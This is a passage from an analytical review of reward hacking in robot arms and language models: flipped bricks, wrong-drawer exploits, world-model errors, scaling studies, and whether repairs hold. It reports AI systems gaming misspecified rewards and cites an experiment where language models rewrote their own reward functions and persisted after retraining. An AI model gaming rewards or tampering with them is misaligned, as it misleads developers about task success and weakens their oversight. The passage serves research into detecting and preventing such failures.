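These rates still apply only to particular set-ups. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the pot stood where a badly chosen arm would hit it. Researchers also tend to write papers about tasks where they found a problem, so averaging the rates in those papers would probably overstate how often robot training goes wrong. A fairer estimate would need a sample of tasks chosen before anyone knew which had loopholes.

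### What to record about a new case

Ulurmak and Kurban list what a defensible report of an exploit should state. Their list covers the unit being counted, whether the model had access to the scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. They have language models in mind, but nearly all of it carries over to robot arms. A report on an arm should also include:

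- The reward and success check as code, with the version of the simulator, since a description in words can hide which point the code reads or whether the table can move.
- The stage of training at which the exploit appeared, and whether it later went away.
- A comparison with a corrected reward, trained from the same starting policy for the same length of time.
- Video of attempts picked by a fixed rule. *CriticHack* illustrates its drawer task with the first test scene, whatever happened in it.
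- The dull failures from the same experiment, even if they get only a line each.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare an exploit the researchers want to catch. If a share f of runs develops the exploit, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For an exploit that develops in one run out of five, that chance is 33 per cent with five runs and 11 per cent with ten. Bringing it below 5 per cent takes 14 runs, which require little compute for a small simulated arm but a lot for a large vision-language-action model.

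Most of this takes little work for a team that has already found the exploit. For the flipped brick, a short paragraph would have been enough to give the faulty line of code, how many of the ten arms flipped the brick, when they started and stopped, and what the same ten did after the reference point was moved.

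## Simulator bugs or evidence about capable agents

Even an exact count of exploits would not settle what we can infer from them about other systems. One view is that exploits are ordinary engineering errors, another is that they will get harder to avoid as learning algorithms improve, and a third is that they are real but say very little about an advanced system's goals. These views can be compatible, and each fits some of the evidence badly.

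### The case for ordinary errors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue". Its debugging table lists reward hacking alongside simulator bugs, observation bugs and action bugs. If the reward rises but the real task metric doesn't, the developer should look for a loophole in the reward. If the behaviour looks impossible, the developer should suspect the simulator and try to reproduce the behaviour with a scripted policy. Both checks depend on logging the real metric separately from the reward.

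The flipped Lego brick supports this view. The flip was easy to see on video, it came from one badly chosen reference point in the reward, and Popov and colleagues' final agent stacked the bricks reliably.

Irpan had a similar reaction to a well-known example from OpenAI, in which a boat in a racing game collected power-ups because they were worth more points than finishing the race. Irpan found it "blindingly obvious" that a wrong reward would produce strange behaviour. Irpan is also tired of stories about superhuman machines going wrong and sees no reason to speculate that far when present-day examples are common.

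Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call specification gaming "a good sign" for someone developing learning algorithms, who wants to know whether an agent can achieve its objective, whatever the objective is. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if the agent uses a loophole. They also blame the gaming on the specification, not the algorithm.

If exploits are ordinary errors, developers should notice them quickly and the corrections should hold. The wrong-drawer case fits this view poorly, because the success rate and the reward model's accuracy both looked fine. The researchers caught the problem because they had defined opening the wrong drawer as a separate outcome.

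### The case for a failure of abstraction

In the same post, Krakovna and colleagues argue that even simulator bugs deserve more attention. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They consider this relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer had a simplified picture of the physics, and the robot exploited an error in it.

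Their real-world counterpart is a system that optimises road traffic. Its designers might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent could find one.

They also argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that satisfies a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. Correct specification therefore matters more as algorithms improve. It also gets harder, because tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

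If they are right, stronger learners should exploit the same flawed reward more, at least when the exploit is hard to find.

### The case that exploits reveal little about goals

Some alignment researchers accept that exploits happen and may become more common, but deny that they show a system wants reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, which does not require the policy to represent the reward, let alone value it. These researchers point to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness without making them pursue fitness as such.

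They also complain that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. A policy may find an unintended way to earn reward, as when the arm pushed the can, or it may pursue the reward value itself, for instance by rewriting the reward code. The second kind of policy would choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

In all the main robot cases, the robot earned reward in an unintended way. In *Pick And Place*, the reward is not among the policy's inputs, so after training the policy acts the same way whether or not anyone computes a reward. An arm that had learned to flip bricks would keep flipping them.

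The argument is weaker for systems that plan, because a planner may search directly for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Language models also complicate it, because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen the reasoning about reward learned from that text. Even where the argument holds, a policy that opens the wrong drawer out of habit is still a problem for the robot's owner.

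### Exploits that a better learner would leave

The claim about stronger learners depends on which behaviour is easier to find and which one pays more. If each attempt has probability p of hitting on a behaviour, the chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the intended behaviour earns a reward of 100 and turns up once in 1,000 attempts, while an exploit earns 120 and turns up once in a million. In 10,000 attempts, a learner will almost certainly find the intended behaviour but has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the exploit. In 10 million attempts, it will almost certainly find both, and the exploit earns the higher reward.

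If the exploit is easier to find than another solution but gives less reward, a short search ends with the exploit, while a longer search finds the solution with more reward.

Irpan thinks getting stuck is the more common problem. One of his examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for its forward speed, which in one run ended up moving along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned to fall forward, then to throw itself into a backflip, and that by then pushing itself along upside down was easier than getting up and running. In another failed run, a simulated arm that was supposed to reach for a point spun instead. Its random starting weights happened to produce near-maximum forces, and exploration never led it to a different behavior.

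The flipped brick belongs with these examples, because stacking would have earned more. It is therefore poor evidence that stronger learners exploit more. Other exploits are harder to dismiss, because they pay as well as the intended behaviour or better:

| The exploit earns | Examples | What a better learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Less | Flipped brick, HalfCheetah on its back | Leave the exploit |
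| The same | Moved table, pushed can, shoved pot | Keep whichever behaviour succeeds more often or faster |
| More | Boat collecting power-ups | Find the exploit and stay with it |

A reward that checks only the final scene gives a learner no particular incentive to switch from pushing the can to lifting it, even if the learner becomes equally reliable at both.

The wrong-drawer case doesn't fit neatly into one row. In attempts by the main starting policy, Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures. For the second starting policy in *CriticHack*, which worked with a different drawer layout, wrong-object failures scored higher, averaging .70 against .63 for successes. Whether a better learner would stop using the exploit may therefore depend on details that nobody chose deliberately.

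### Experiments on capability

*CriticHack* cites Pan and colleagues (2022) for the finding that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more effectively. They built four simulated environments with misspecified rewards, none involving a robot arm. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward and less of the true one.

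In some cases, the agent abruptly switched to a different behaviour past a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions and warned that they make monitoring difficult, because a weaker agent's good behaviour gives little sign that one is coming.

For robots, the evidence is thinner. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour. They call one question "largely undeveloped": how far one can optimise a robot policy against a learned judge before the score stops tracking the task. They also say that researchers had shown only language models learning to satisfy a final-state check without doing the task. Their literature search closed in July 2026, so it missed the shoved pot, which Deng and colleagues reported in August.

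*CriticHack* varied the amount of training but not the size of the policy. With Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures increased at every saved stage as the policy drifted further from its starting point. Drift alone didn't cause the increase, because policies trained on rewards without the flaw drifted about as far.

Tests of model size come mostly from language models and multimodal models, which also take in images, and they disagree. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports these hacking rates, in per cent, under the better of its reward designs:

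| Model size, in parameters | Clean data | Ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| 4 billion | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| 8 billion | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| 32 billion | 11.9 | 15.8 |

Larger models hacked the reward less here, but the problem did not disappear. A cruder reward based only on the outcome favored the wrong behavior at every model size.

*SpecBench* (2026), which tested coding agents, also found smaller gaps in stronger models. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on hidden tests of the same software. Part of that gap may be incompetence, since a weak programmer who honestly tries to meet the specification will also fail some hidden tests.

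*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with a weak model as the judge. A separate panel of judges rated the larger models' answers higher. But as training went on, the share of points newly credited by the weak judge that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three models.

In the coding tasks in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size, a result closer to the jumps Pan and colleagues found. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended training with hack rates between 45 and 50 per cent. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* similarly argues that many recent hacks were too difficult for any model before 2024, and predicts that the rate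 of hacking will jump once models can carry them out.

The results may be compatible if the difficulty of the exploit and the difficulty of the honest task both matter. A model that can't work out how to fool the evaluator won't do so, which produces a threshold. Above the threshold, a model that finds the real task hard has more use for a shortcut than one that finds it easy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports the second point with tests of five recent models on text games, where in most cases the models cheated more as the games got harder. The same explanation would fit the arm that flipped its brick because it couldn't yet stack.

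This is a conjecture, and Ulurmak and Kurban decline to infer a general effect of scale from published hacking rates, because the models also differ in training, prompting and tasks. Their objection applies strongly to *SpecBench*, which compares unrelated models, but less to the medical experiment, which used one model family and the same training settings.

The evidence suggests that exploitation doesn't always grow with capability. Krakovna and colleagues' narrower claim is still consistent with this evidence, because it concerns intricate exploits that weaker learners can't find.

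*SimHack* (2026) reports that the initial hacking rate does not reliably predict when an exploit will take over, because much depends on how training unfolds. It fitted a small simulator of training to a few reference runs of coding models. The simulator predicted the onset of hacking in new runs with reasonable accuracy, even when the model size or learning rate changed. This is consistent with the success of *CriticHack*'s check on the starting policy, which compares the scores of different outcomes to predict whether a failure will spread, but does not predict when.

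### Whether exploits survive on real robots

An exploit that depends on a simulator bug should fail on hardware, and shoving the pot mostly did. But the wrong-drawer policies kept opening the wrong drawer on a real arm, because opening a drawer doesn't require unrealistic physics. A real arm could surely flip a brick too.

*CriticHack* also used Robometer to score videos of its hardware trials. The starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with .10 across all its trials. By the rule that had worked on the simulated drawer task, training a real arm on these scores should also make wrong-object failures more common. The researchers didn't run that training, but Liang and colleagues had already seen another reward model reinforce wrong-object mistakes on a real arm.

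Newer methods may produce more exploits of false physics. *WoVR* (2026) trains vision-language-action models inside a learned world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts. In one example, the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the real robot fails at the same attempt. If such episodes count as successes, training pushes the policy to exploit the world model's systematic errors.

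*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up, identifies two things that make this worse. Highly random exploration makes the robot's movements less smooth, which leads to more false predictions, and errors accumulate over long tasks.

If a policy learns a grasp that works only in the world model, it will fail on the real robot. In that respect, these cases are ordinary bugs. But a developer can't fix them by correcting one line of code, because the error is somewhere in the weights of a large network. *WoVR* addresses this by continuing to refine the world model as the policy changes.

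### Whether repairs hold

A reward used for training has to meet a higher standard than a score used for sorting recordings. Wan and colleagues explain that occasional errors average out when the recordings were made without access to the score. But training searches for behaviour that scores highly, so a single rare situation with a wrong score can ruin the reward. Removing most of the loopholes may therefore achieve little if the search can still reach one that remains.

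Some repairs led directly to another exploit. In Irpan's second-hand story, the robot threw the hammer after a bonus was added for picking it up. After Krcah corrected the height measure, the creature swung its foot into the air instead of jumping.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a mistake that could explain the hammer case. People's reward functions often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about. Picking up the hammer matters only as a way to drive the nail, but the agent received the bonus for picking it up whether or not it drove the nail. A grasp bonus in a stacking task has the same weakness. Their explanation doesn't cover Krcah's creatures, because the repair in that case added no bonus for an intermediate step and only changed which part of the body the code measured.

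Other repairs worked. Returning the unnamed objects to their places stopped training from encouraging wrong stacks, and Deng and colleagues' contact score kept shoves rare in every run. Both reduce the reward for unwanted behaviour without adding a subgoal.

That approach can also go wrong, as it did when *CriticHack*'s stricter rule against moving any unnamed object wiped out most of the successes.

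The documented sequences include at most two or three rounds of repair, too few to tell whether the remaining loopholes become rarer and harder to reach or whether each repair tends to open a new one. Good examples support the engineering view, but the hammer and the jumping creatures don't fit the prediction that a correction will hold.

### Whether an exploit requires knowledge of the designer's intent

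An arm can exploit a reward without representing what its designer intended. The early controllers had no information about their designers, and random variation and selection were enough to find the exploits.

This is true even of an artificial form of reward tampering. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated arm had to reach a target. The arm also received a bonus if it stayed in a certain region for several frames, as if it were holding down a button that corrupted its reward. Random movement was very unlikely to keep it there, so the arm typically discovered the bonus only when the target happened to lie inside the region and reaching for the target took it there.

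Once this happened in an episode, TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently learned to exploit the region. The arm then did worse at its real task than an arm trained without the bonus.

Language models can also find exploits by predicting the evaluator's mistakes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* measured whether coding models could judge if a solution met the intended task, predict what the evaluator would accept, and identify a way to exploit the difference. Visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed this ability. That doesn't prove that the ability caused the hacking, but a model with it wouldn't have to wait, as the arm did, for the target to land in the right place.

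There is limited evidence that simple gaming can lead agents to pursue the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to, but in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and the series of tasks was artificial. The review describes the evidence as weak but positive.

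The rate is about as low as one would expect if training on reward does not normally make reward a system's goal. But the behaviour also persisted after retraining and after attempts to make the models harmless, which is harder to reconcile with that view. The experiment doesn't establish the models' motive, because a model might rewrite its reward function for several reasons.

The vision-language-action model that learned to push the can contained a language model, so it could in principle have represented what the designers wanted. But training would strengthen any push that happened to work, so the model could have learned to push without representing their intent.
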